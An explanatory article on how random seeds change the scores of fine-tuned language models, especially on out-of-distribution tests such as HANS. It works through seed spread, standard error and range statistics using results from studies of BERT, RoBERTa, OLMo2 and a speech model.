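# Random-seed variation in out-of-distribution tests of fine-tuned language models, and how many seeds a fair comparison needs

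## What does a random seed change, and what is an out-of-distribution test?

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on examples of a particular task. Parts of this process are random, and a random seed is the number that fixes the random choices. To find out which of two fine-tuning methods is better, researchers usually train a model with each and compare their scores on the same test questions. A different seed would change the scores, usually very little on questions that resemble the training data but sometimes a great deal on questions of another kind.

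Suppose a team compares methods A and B. With seed 1, A's model answers 84.3% of the ordinary test questions correctly and B's answers 84.2%, so they are practically tied. On a second test, with questions unlike the training data, A scores 62% and B scores 54%, and the team concludes that A generalises better. A colleague then reruns the same code with seed 2. The ordinary scores hardly change, but on the second test A now scores 43% and B scores 58%. A has gone from eight points ahead to fifteen points behind, with no change to the methods or the data. Many teams would miss this because they stop after one run. Fine-tuning large models is expensive, and comparisons across several seeds are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

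### What the seed controls

A language model consists largely of weights, numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning starts with the weights from earlier training (pretraining) and often adds a few new ones. In the classic setup, the new weights form a classifier, a small layer on top of the model that uses the model's internal representation of a text to choose a label. These weights have no pretrained values, so the software sets them at random. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Google's BERT model with 340 million weights. The classifier had 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the total, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. All the other weights started from the same values in every run.

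Larger models often get an adapter instead. The commonest kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix W* frozen and trains a small correction beside it:

W = W* + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank r, is far smaller than the dimensions of W*, and α is a constant. As Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) explain in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, the default is to fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, and training begins exactly at the pretrained model whatever the seed. The seed has its effect from the first update onwards, because the adjustment to B depends on what is in A. (If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.)

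Some set-ups add no new weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to train a model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Some of the models it tests write the label as a word, using their existing output layer. If all of such a model's weights are trained without an adapter, every run starts from identical weights.

The seed still matters there because it also affects training. It sets the order of the training examples, which the software processes in small batches, adjusting the weights after each one. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a fraction of the model's internal values at each step (a tenth in the BERT runs just described) so that the result doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. The seed determines which values are switched off.

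Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the initial weights and the example order and ran every combination, for a total of 625 runs on each of three small tasks. Fixing either seed barely reduced the variation. On RTE, a small inference task, the standard deviation across all runs was 0.069. It averaged 0.066 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.067 among runs with the same example order.

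In practice, one number usually controls all the random choices. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a widely used training program, has a setting called "seed", which is 42 by default, and an optional "data_seed" that controls the example order separately. *Trainer* sets the seed when training begins, which is too late to affect the random weights of a classifier that the user's code has already created. To make those weights reproducible, the documentation recommends creating the model with a special function. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared 42 with four other seeds on 13 language tasks and found that no seed was better on all of them, although some practitioners believe 42 is lucky.

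### What the seed leaves out

Two runs with the same seed can still end differently. One reason is that computers round after every arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into thousands of parallel pieces, and the order in which it combines them can vary. PyTorch is a standard library for training neural networks. According to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), several fast routines for attention, the central operation in a language model, are non-deterministic by default in the pass that computes how to adjust the weights. Users can switch on a deterministic mode, which is often slower.

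That mode helps only when all runs use the same kind of machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. Researchers who want to vary only the seed therefore keep the hardware and software versions constant across runs, as in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024).

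Even a difference in the last digit of one weight can change the model that training produces. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image-recognition network twice, identically except that they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, one copy was at 41% accuracy and the other at 31%. Both finished near 90%, but they were different models. Across 100 runs, GPU noise alone produced a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points in accuracy, random initial weights alone 0.23, and all sources together 0.26. A small language model behaved in much the same way. These networks started from random weights, so the figures may not carry over to fine-tuning. If training amplifies any small difference to about the same final size, that would explain the BERT result,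 because removing one source of randomness would barely reduce the variation as long as another remained.

The larger omission is the training data, which is only one sample of the examples that could have been collected and stays the same when the seed changes. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks, two of them with BERT, and repeated training 200 times for each source of variation. Redrawing the training set from the available data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the example order. They measured this on data like the training data, and the proportions may differ on other data. A comparison over seeds alone shows which method does better when trained on this particular set, but the other method might do better with a new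 one.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from that data. Most of the careful work on seeds and OOD tests concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

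The usual training set is MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The premises come from existing texts and transcripts, and for each one a paid annotator wrote three hypotheses, one per label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that targets shortcuts a model might pick up from such data. The simplest shortcut, word overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

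| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment | entailment |
| HANS | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | not entailment | entailment |

The shortcut ignores word order but still gives the right answer on the MNLI pair. It fails on the HANS pair, because the fact that the doctors visited the lawyer does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctors.

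MNLI contains little evidence against the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut, that negation means contradiction. That leaves at most 128 of the nearly 393,000 training pairs as clear evidence against word overlap. A test set from the same source has the same imbalance, so a model that uses the shortcut loses almost no accuracy on it.

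HANS removes the imbalance. It covers three related shortcuts, with ten sentence templates for each and 1,000 examples per template. The shortcut works on pairs from half of the templates and fails on the rest. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailment". A model that always follows the shortcuts gets one half right and the other half wrong, so it scores 50% overall, the same as guessing. The informative score is therefore the one on the half where the shortcuts fail. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on that half.

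A test set built in this way to expose a particular weakness is called a challenge set. Other OOD tests are much milder. MNLI's training data covers five of its ten genres, and its test data also includes the other five, such as letters and face-to-face conversations. ESIM, a strong model of the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. Annotators wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions, so any shortcut that works on the familiar genres probably works on the rest. The term "out-of-distribution" therefore covers shifts that barely lower a model's accuracy as well as shifts that push it far below chance.

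The same contrast exists outside NLI. Some tests of prompt-safety classifiers use ordinary chat traffic from a new source. Others use harmless prompts that look harmful, so their wording suggests the wrong answer, much as it does in HANS. The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained flagged between 27% and 66% of these harmless prompts as unsafe.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The 100 models differed far more on HANS than on MNLI. This study made MNLI and HANS the standard pair for studying the effects of seeds.

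### Three sources of noise in a score

One reason to be cautious about a model's score is that it can vary between training runs. Researchers usually measure this variation by the seed spread, which is the standard deviation of the score across runs that differ only in their seed.

Another source of variation is the test's finite set of questions, since a different, equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. This is called item sampling error. For a model that answers a share p of N independent questions correctly, its standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)/N). In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each count has a standard deviation of about 5, so the second model's lead is too small to show that it is better, even if each model would repeat its answers exactly.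 With 1,000 questions and a score of 56%, item sampling error falls to 1.6 percentage points.

Models that write out their answers add a third source of variation. They normally choose each next word at random, according to probabilities that the model computes, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. (A BERT classifier outputs its highest-scoring label and has no noise of this kind.) *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a direct measurement from fixed models that answered competition mathematics problems under three sampling seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30. Wang groups training-run variation with this generation noise, since both persist when the questions stay the same, but they need different remedies. Drawing more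 answers from one model takes little compute and averages out generation noise, but it doesn't show what another training run would have produced.

An error bar for one source of variation does not cover the others. Repeating a test with new seeds keeps the questions fixed and so leaves out item sampling error, a limitation that *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) notes for its own three-seed figures. It is also a mistake to treat an interval computed from the test questions as if it covered variation from training. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples with seed 42 lowered an error score by 0.010, and the interval calculated from the test items, 0.001 to 0.020, excluded zero. When the team retrained at four training-set sizes with three new seeds, the improvement did not reappear, and the average error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407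 at every size.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose the team in the invented case runs method A with five seeds and gets scores of 62, 43, 69, 51 and 55 on the second test. The scores add up to 280, so the mean is 280/5 = 56.

The sample standard deviation, s, describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄,

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

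The five differences from the mean are 6, −13, 13, −5 and −1. Their squares add up to 400. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives 100, and the square root is 10, so the seed spread is 10 points.

The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean itself. It is s/√n, here 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with five new seeds, the resulting means would have a standard deviation of roughly that size. More runs shrink the standard error but not the seed spread, which is a property of the method and the test. The gain is slow, too: halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, 20 instead of five. (Turning it into a confidence interval takes one more step, which matters when runs are few.)

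The divisor is n − 1 because the team has to measure the differences from the mean of its own five scores. That mean is always at least as close to the scores as the unknown true mean is, so the squared differences are too small on average, and the smaller divisor corrects for this. Zhou and colleagues divide by n instead. So does Wang, who applies the formula to test questions, where n is in the hundreds and the choice makes no practical difference. With five seeds, dividing by n would reduce the spread of 10 points to 8.9, and with three seeds it would make any spread 18% smaller.

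## How large was the spread between seeds in the first large studies?

Some of the earliest evidence came from small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained networks to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from a set assigned to that symbol. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. On new strings of the same kind, 50 runs with different seeds all scored between 99.73% and 99.88%. On strings of 11 to 15 symbols, they scored between 0.15% and 97.6%, with a seed spread of 20.6 percentage points. The network that scored highest on these longer strings scored lowest on strings with repeated symbols, at 45.7%.

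Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 small networks to look up three-bit strings in tables and to chain two lookups. On chained lookups withheld from training, the average score was 19.6%, but about 2% of the networks scored above 80%. The difference probably came from the order of the training examples rather than the initial weights, because retraining 1,000 times from the initial weights of one of the best networks gave similar results to retraining 1,000 times from those of one of the worst.

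In both experiments, the researchers had deliberately kept certain kinds of example out of the training data. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to test whether models would vary as much after training on natural language without such exclusions.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Each run made three passes through the MNLI training set. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test of 9,815 MNLI examples.

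The 100 models also largely agreed on individual examples. On average, two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, so for 72% of the test set the seed did not affect whether the answer was correct. Some of the 526 have doubtful labels. Others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as that a forearm is longer than a couple of inches. The models split evenly on only eight examples.

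HANS has six categories, one where each of its three shortcuts works and one where each fails. The first shortcut is word overlap. The second is to accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, which would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The third is to accept any complete clause in the premise, which would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The table gives accuracy over the 100 runs, in per cent.

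| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, shortcut works | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Run of words, shortcut works | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 0.5 |
| Clause, shortcut works | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Word overlap, shortcut fails | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Run of words, shortcut fails | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Clause, shortcut fails | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

One category, with scores ranging from 5% to 55%, accounts for most of the variation. McCoy and colleagues call the other five reasonably consistent, and by comparison they are. Still, one of those five ranges from 3% to 24%, which is wide compared with the 1.2 points on MNLI. The other four are steady partly because three score close to 100% and one scores close to zero, where scores have little room to move.

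In the most variable category, which has five templates, accuracy on subject-object swaps (such as the pair about the doctors who visited the lawyer) ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a seed spread of 17 points. The template with prepositional phrases ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists", "The artists saw the manager") had an even wider range, from 4% to 76%. Accuracy on passive sentences hardly varied because every model failed on them, with the best of the 100 getting 4%.

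These numbers come from one training recipe. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reused the recipe and notes that training for more than ten passes through the data, at the same learning rate, raises HANS scores significantly. So at least the level of the scores depends on the recipe as well as on BERT and MNLI.

### Eight models and fifteen test sets

McCoy and colleagues had studied one model and one challenge set in depth. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) followed up by looking for the same instability in more models and test sets, with fewer runs. They trained eight NLI models with ten seeds each: base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which are pretrained models of similar design, and two versions of the older ESIM. They trained the models on MNLI combined with SNLI, an earlier NLI collection, and tested them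 on three standard test sets and twelve "analysis sets" meant to probe particular abilities or weaknesses.

The next table shows their results for BERT-base. The last column is a ratio that adjusts for the size of the test set.

| Test set | Content | Examples | Mean accuracy (%) | Seed spread (points) | Size-normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | standard test | 9,842 | 91.2 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
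| MNLI mismatched | genres absent from training | 9,832 | 84.9 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| MNLI matched | same genres as training | 9,815 | 84.7 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Stress test, spelling | MNLI pairs with errors | 8,243 | 76.9 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Stress test, length | MNLI pairs of mismatched length | 9,815 | 81.8 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| SICK | rewritten captions | 9,841 | 57.2 | 0.35 | 1.48 |
| Break NLI | SNLI-like pairs with swapped words | 8,193 | 95.5 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
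| SNLI-hard | SNLI without the easy giveaways | 3,261 | 81.3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Stress test, negation | distracting negation | 9,815 | 55.4 | 0.65 | 2.70 |
| EQUATE, natural | real text about quantities | 1,384 | 60.3 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Stress test, antonyms | pairs that turn on opposites | 1,561 | 65.0 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Stress test, word overlap | distracting overlap | 9,815 | 59.6 | 0.90 | 3.70 |
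| HANS | templates | 30,000 | 62.3 | 1.51 | 10.95 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | rule-built arithmetic | 8,318 | 39.4 | 3.47 | 13.17 |
| Stress test, numerical | rule-built arithmetic | 7,596 | 39.0 | 3.76 | 13.65 |

Whether a test set was out-of-distribution predicted little about BERT's seed spread here. The spread stayed below one point on nine of the twelve analysis sets, and it was as small on mismatched MNLI as on matched MNLI. Large drops in accuracy did not reliably bring a large spread either. SNLI-hard leaves out examples that a model can solve from telltale wording alone. BERT scored ten points lower on it than on SNLI, but the spread was only 0.40 points. BERT scored 27 points lower on SICK than on MNLI, with a spread of 0.35 points.

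Only HANS, the numerical stress test and the synthetic part of EQUATE had a spread above one point. The last two are nearly the same test, since the stress test makes up about 91% of EQUATE's synthetic part, judging by their sizes. The evidence for very large spreads in BERT therefore comes from HANS and one collection of arithmetic problems.

Rules or templates generated both sets. Zhou and colleagues argue that such examples are so similar that a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together, and they support this by decomposing the variance. But rules also produced the spelling, length and Break NLI sets, where scores varied little between seeds, so generating examples by rule is not enough to cause a large spread. Those three sets alter or imitate naturally varied sentences, so their examples may have stayed more diverse than those in HANS.

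The spread also depended on the model. On the negation test, XLNet-large had a spread of 3.25 points, five times BERT-base's. On HANS, the six pretrained models had spreads between 0.99 and 1.78 points, while plain ESIM had a spread of 0.15. ESIM's mean score there was 49.9%, about what a model gets by following the shortcuts every time, so its scores varied little because it failed in the same way in every run. Larger models were not necessarily more stable. RoBERTa-large scored much higher than RoBERTa-base on the numerical test (61.3% against 52.8%), but its spread was also larger (5.25 points against 3.39).

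A spread of that size can make a comparison of single runs worthless. On matched MNLI, RoBERTa-large averaged 90.0% and XLNet-large 89.5%. If scores follow a normal distribution with the measured means and spreads, RoBERTa would score higher in about 98% of single-run comparisons. On the numerical test, RoBERTa averaged 61.3% and XLNet 62.1%, and XLNet would score higher in only about 55% of single-run comparisons. Even ten runs of each model are not enough to show which is better on that test.

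The study also covered reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Two challenge sets add a distracting sentence that contains a wrong answer. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. BERT's seed spread rose from 0.13 points on the standard test to 0.57 on the harder challenge set, and XLNet's rose from 0.39 to 1.18. These increases are modest compared with those on the numerical test.

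### What the ratio of 27 means

The number that people are likeliest to remember from this study is 27, the largest value of the size-normalised ratio. Zhou and colleagues define the ratio as

(spread on the test set / spread on matched MNLI) × √(size of the test set / size of matched MNLI).

The second factor, the square root of the test set's size relative to MNLI, corrects for the greater noise in small test sets. If a model's answers to different examples varied independently between seeds, the spread of the average would shrink with the square root of the number of examples. A set a quarter the size of MNLI would then have twice the spread, even if its examples were no less stable.

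For BERT, the raw spread on HANS is 6.3 times the spread on MNLI (1.51/0.24). HANS has about three times as many examples as the MNLI test, so adjusting for test size multiplies this ratio by √(30,000/9,815), or 1.75, which gives about 11. The adjustment lowers the ratio for SNLI-hard, which has only a third as many examples as the MNLI test. Its raw spread is 1.7 times MNLI's, and the adjusted ratio is 0.95.

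The figure of 27 is for RoBERTa-large on the numerical test, where the raw spread is 5.25 points, compared with 0.17 on MNLI. The raw ratio is about 31, and the adjustment lowers it because the numerical test is smaller than MNLI. The paper's introduction describes the figure as a comparison of variances, but the ratio of the raw variances (the squares of the spreads) would be about 950.

The adjustment assumes that answers are independent, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they attribute the instability to dependence between answers. The ratio is still useful for finding sets where independence fails, since a value far above 1 means that the spread is larger than expected from the set's size. It is a poor guide to how far a reported score might move, so anyone comparing two methods needs the raw spread in points. On HANS, RoBERTa-base has a higher ratio than BERT-base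 (15.4 against 11) although its scores varied less (1.02 points against 1.51), because its MNLI scores were steadier still.

### Why HANS moved by 50 points in one study and 4 in the other

Zhou and colleagues tested BERT with ten seeds and saw a gap of about 4 points between its best and worst HANS scores. McCoy and colleagues used the same version of BERT on the same challenge set and reported ranges of 50 and 66 points. The two results are compatible, and most of the difference comes from what each team measured.

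One reason is the number of runs, because a range depends on the two most extreme results and more runs give more chances of an extreme one. For normally distributed data, SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives an expected range of 5.02 standard deviations for 100 draws. For ten draws, the expected range is 3.08 standard deviations. The same method on the same test would therefore have an expected range about 63% wider in a study with 100 runs than in one with ten. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with the number of runs, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it.

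Dividing a range by the right figure makes the studies comparable. The range of 1.2 points over 100 runs on MNLI implies a seed spread of 1.2/5.02, or 0.24, which is what Zhou and colleagues measured directly. (The method is less reliable when scores pile up near 0% or 100%, as they do on subject-object swaps.)

The larger reason is that the 50- and 66-point ranges each cover only part of HANS. The category that ran from 5% to 55% is one sixth of the examples. If accuracy on the other five sixths did not change, that category's 12-point spread would produce a spread of 12/6 = 2 points on the whole set. This is close to the 1.51 points that Zhou and colleagues found, given that their models had also trained on SNLI. Subject-object swaps are one thirtieth of HANS, so a change from 0% to 66% on them moves the overall score by only 2.2 points.

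Averaging scores across templates does little to reduce the spread when those scores tend to rise and fall together. The five templates in the most variable category have spreads of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. Their average would have a spread of about 6 if the scores varied independently and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The measured spread was 12, so a seed that did well on one template usually did well on the others too. The overall HANS score varies less mainly because it also includes many examples on which the models almost always succeed or almost always fail.

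Choosing the template after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast further. HANS has 30 templates, and the most variable one looks unstable partly because it was selected for its variability. It would be fairer to compare it with the most variable of 30 slices of MNLI than with the MNLI average. The effect would remain after this correction, since each template has 1,000 examples and independent changes in the answers could produce a spread of at most 1.6 points. But the relevant figure for the uncertainty in a typical published HANS score is 1.51 points, because the range of 0% to 66% describes a particular weakness of BERT.

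### Variation from pretraining

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all 100 of their models from one pretrained BERT, and they conjectured that results would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) tested this with 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. Models fine-tuned from the same copy gave the same answer on 93.6% of MNLI examples, almost exactly McCoy and colleagues' figure, and on 88.3% of the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail. For models from different copies, agreement fell to 90.1% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

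Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each on a new task in which every example used cities from only one of two regions. On questions that mixed the regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' losses at the end of pretraining were within 5% of each other. Here too the range comes mostly from a few exceptional runs, since only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Fine-tuning seven of the models again with 14 seeds each changed the results much less, except for models near the borderline between success and failure.

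When a team is choosing between two ways to fine-tune a particular pretrained model, the relevant variation comes from the fine-tuning seeds. Showing that one method suits BERT-like models in general also requires testing models pretrained with several seeds, because all runs from a single checkpoint start with whatever that checkpoint happened to learn.

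## Does the spread persist in today's large language models?

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have at most a few hundred million weights. Current open models have billions or hundreds of billions, and researchers often fine-tune them with an adapter on far fewer examples. Few teams repeat such runs with more than three seeds, so recent estimates of seed spread are less precise than those from McCoy and colleagues' hundred runs. The recent estimates still include very large spreads on OOD tests, along with some small ones.

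### NLI with 128 training examples

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open models on NLI, Meta's OPT (from 2022, up to 30 billion weights) and the Allen Institute for AI's newer OLMo2 (up to 32 billion). They mainly studied whether scores on different OOD tests rise and fall together during training, but they also report results over three runs for each model. Each run trained a LoRA adapter on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. The models used their existing output layer to answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. The team removed all neutral examples, so guessing scores 50%.

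The table shows accuracy in per cent for the largest model in each family. An asterisk marks the in-distribution test. The paper does not define its ± figures, which are presumably standard deviations.

| Test set | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (captions) | 98.0 ± 0.1* | 81.8 ± 24.8 | 96.1 ± 0.1* | 86.8 ± 14.2 |
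| MNLI (mixed genres) | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 87.4 ± 12.0* | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 89.0 ± 5.9* |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 68.2 ± 12.5 | 52.0 ± 1.4 | 50.7 ± 1.1 |
| SciTail (science exams) | 60.7 ± 5.8 | 53.7 ± 9.5 | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 74.7 ± 3.2 |
| RTE (general) | 70.9 ± 1.2 | 69.2 ± 4.0 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 71.2 ± 3.2 |
| HANS (templates) | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 61.5 ± 7.4 | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 59.3 ± 6.2 |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 65.4 ± 2.6 | 68.3 ± 5.4 | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 53.0 ± 1.0 |
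| PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.6 | 49.7 ± 4.1 | 48.6 ± 1.5 |

The models trained on SNLI repeat the pattern seen in BERT. OLMo2's score varies little across seeds on SNLI but has a spread of 5.1 points on MNLI. That spread is larger than the one on HANS, even though MNLI is not a challenge set.

After training on MNLI, by contrast, OLMo2 already varies by 12 points on the in-distribution test. On SNLI its spread is 24.8 points around a mean of 81.8%. Since no score can exceed 100%, three runs can produce those two figures only if one scored near 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the other two averaged at least 96%. Results may vary more after training on MNLI because it mixes several genres, while SNLI consists of image captions, so 128 examples cover much less of MNLI.

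With so few examples, a run can fail to learn the task at all, which makes both kinds of score unstable. Boglioni and colleagues also trained on 32 and 64 examples, and those results help separate this failure from the OOD effect. The next table covers models trained on SNLI.

| Training examples | OLMo2 32B on SNLI* | OLMo2 32B on MNLI | OPT 30B on SNLI* | OPT 30B on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
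| 32 | 67.7 ± 8.8 | 59.0 ± 5.5 | 75.8 ± 8.2 | 62.5 ± 8.5 |
| 64 | 92.7 ± 4.0 | 72.1 ± 8.7 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 4.2 |
| 128 | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 3.9 |

As the training set grows, the in-distribution spread falls from more than 8 points to 0.1. The spread on MNLI is still 4 or 5 points at 128 examples, by which point every run has learned the SNLI task. Three runs are too few to tell whether the MNLI spread is shrinking.

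For each run, the team reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the best in-distribution score, which tends to make results more stable on that test than on the others. The team did not report whether each run drew its own 128 examples. If each did, the spreads include the effects of both the training sample and the seed.

### Small spreads near chance

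Some of the smallest spreads in this study come from models that had learned almost nothing. After training on 32 SNLI examples, OLMo2 13B had a spread of 0.3 points on WNLI and 0.4 on RTE, far below the larger model's 5.1 on MNLI. OLMo2 13B averaged 51.3% on each of those two tests and scored only 52.6% on SNLI itself.

This is a floor effect. If half of a test's answers are "Yes", a model that always answers "Yes" scores 50%, and so does one that always answers "No", so two such runs get identical scores even though they disagree on every question. Runs that guess at random have a spread of only about 1.6 points on 1,000 questions. Scores stay near 50% until the model learns something that helps it tell the two labels apart. ESIM's tiny spread on HANS had a similar cause.

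A larger spread can therefore accompany a better model. After training on 128 MNLI examples, OLMo2 13B scored 52.4 ± 1.0 on WNLI and OLMo2 32B scored 68.2 ± 12.5. Anyone who compared only the spreads would prefer the smaller model, even though its score was close to chance. A training method that lifts some runs above chance will likewise appear to make results less stable.

The spread on SNLI is probably as small as 0.1 points partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but in-distribution scores can also be steady well below that limit. BERT's spread on MNLI was only 0.24 points at 85% accuracy.

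### Unstable in-distribution scores

Failed runs also occur with more training data. In the 2025 study that found no lucky seed, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model about the size of BERT-large, with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. All the tests were in-distribution. The paper calls its measure of spread a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations, calculated with n as the divisor. With n − 1 as the divisor, they are 20.4 points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, 14.3 on COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event) and 13.7 on MultiRC (questions about a paragraph). The spread on QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same) is 0.08.

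Failed runs are a more likely explanation for the spread than the small size of some of these test sets. COPA has 100 questions and RTE has 277, so a handful of changed answers moves the score by several points. But if answers changed independently from seed to seed, the spread could be at most 4.4 points on COPA and 2.8 on RTE. RoBERTa averaged 84.0% on GLUE's version of RTE and 69.6% on SuperGLUE's. Two failed runs at about 47% and three normal ones at about 84.5% would give almost exactly the mean and spread found on SuperGLUE's version.

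The table deserves some caution because some of its figures are inconsistent. On CB, a small inference task, the models average 98.8% accuracy, so two models must both be right on at least 97.6% of the questions on average, but the published figure is 90.2%.

Bad training data can also make a larger model's results depend on the seed. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2 was fine-tuned on a classification task with 40% of the labels wrong. It lost no accuracy with one seed, lost 11% with another, and collapsed with a third. The paper suggests that this much noise puts the model near a threshold where the seed determines whether training succeeds. Few-shot training of a model that handles both images and text was also unstable. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the spread across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score over eight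 object-detection datasets.

High variation across seeds in current models is thus not always caused by the distribution shift. Researchers need to check that in-distribution scores are steady across seeds before attributing the variation to the shift.

### Larger training sets

A speech model passes that check. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a transcription system that feeds audio into a language model with 2 billion weights. They used 460 hours of clearly recorded audiobooks and six seeds, then measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common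 Voice.

All six runs began from identical weights, so the differences came from the order of the training examples, dropout and perhaps hardware noise. Dropout was not the main cause. When the team switched it off and retrained with four of the seeds, 78% of the spread remained on their main measure, which compares error rates between ethnic groups.

A version with 8 billion weights had ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three seeds. These ranges need the same adjustment as those for HANS before the two models can be compared, because the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six normally distributed results and 1.69 for three. Dividing by these factors gives an estimated seed spread on Common Voice of about 3.4 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The larger model may vary less between seeds, but with only three runs, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

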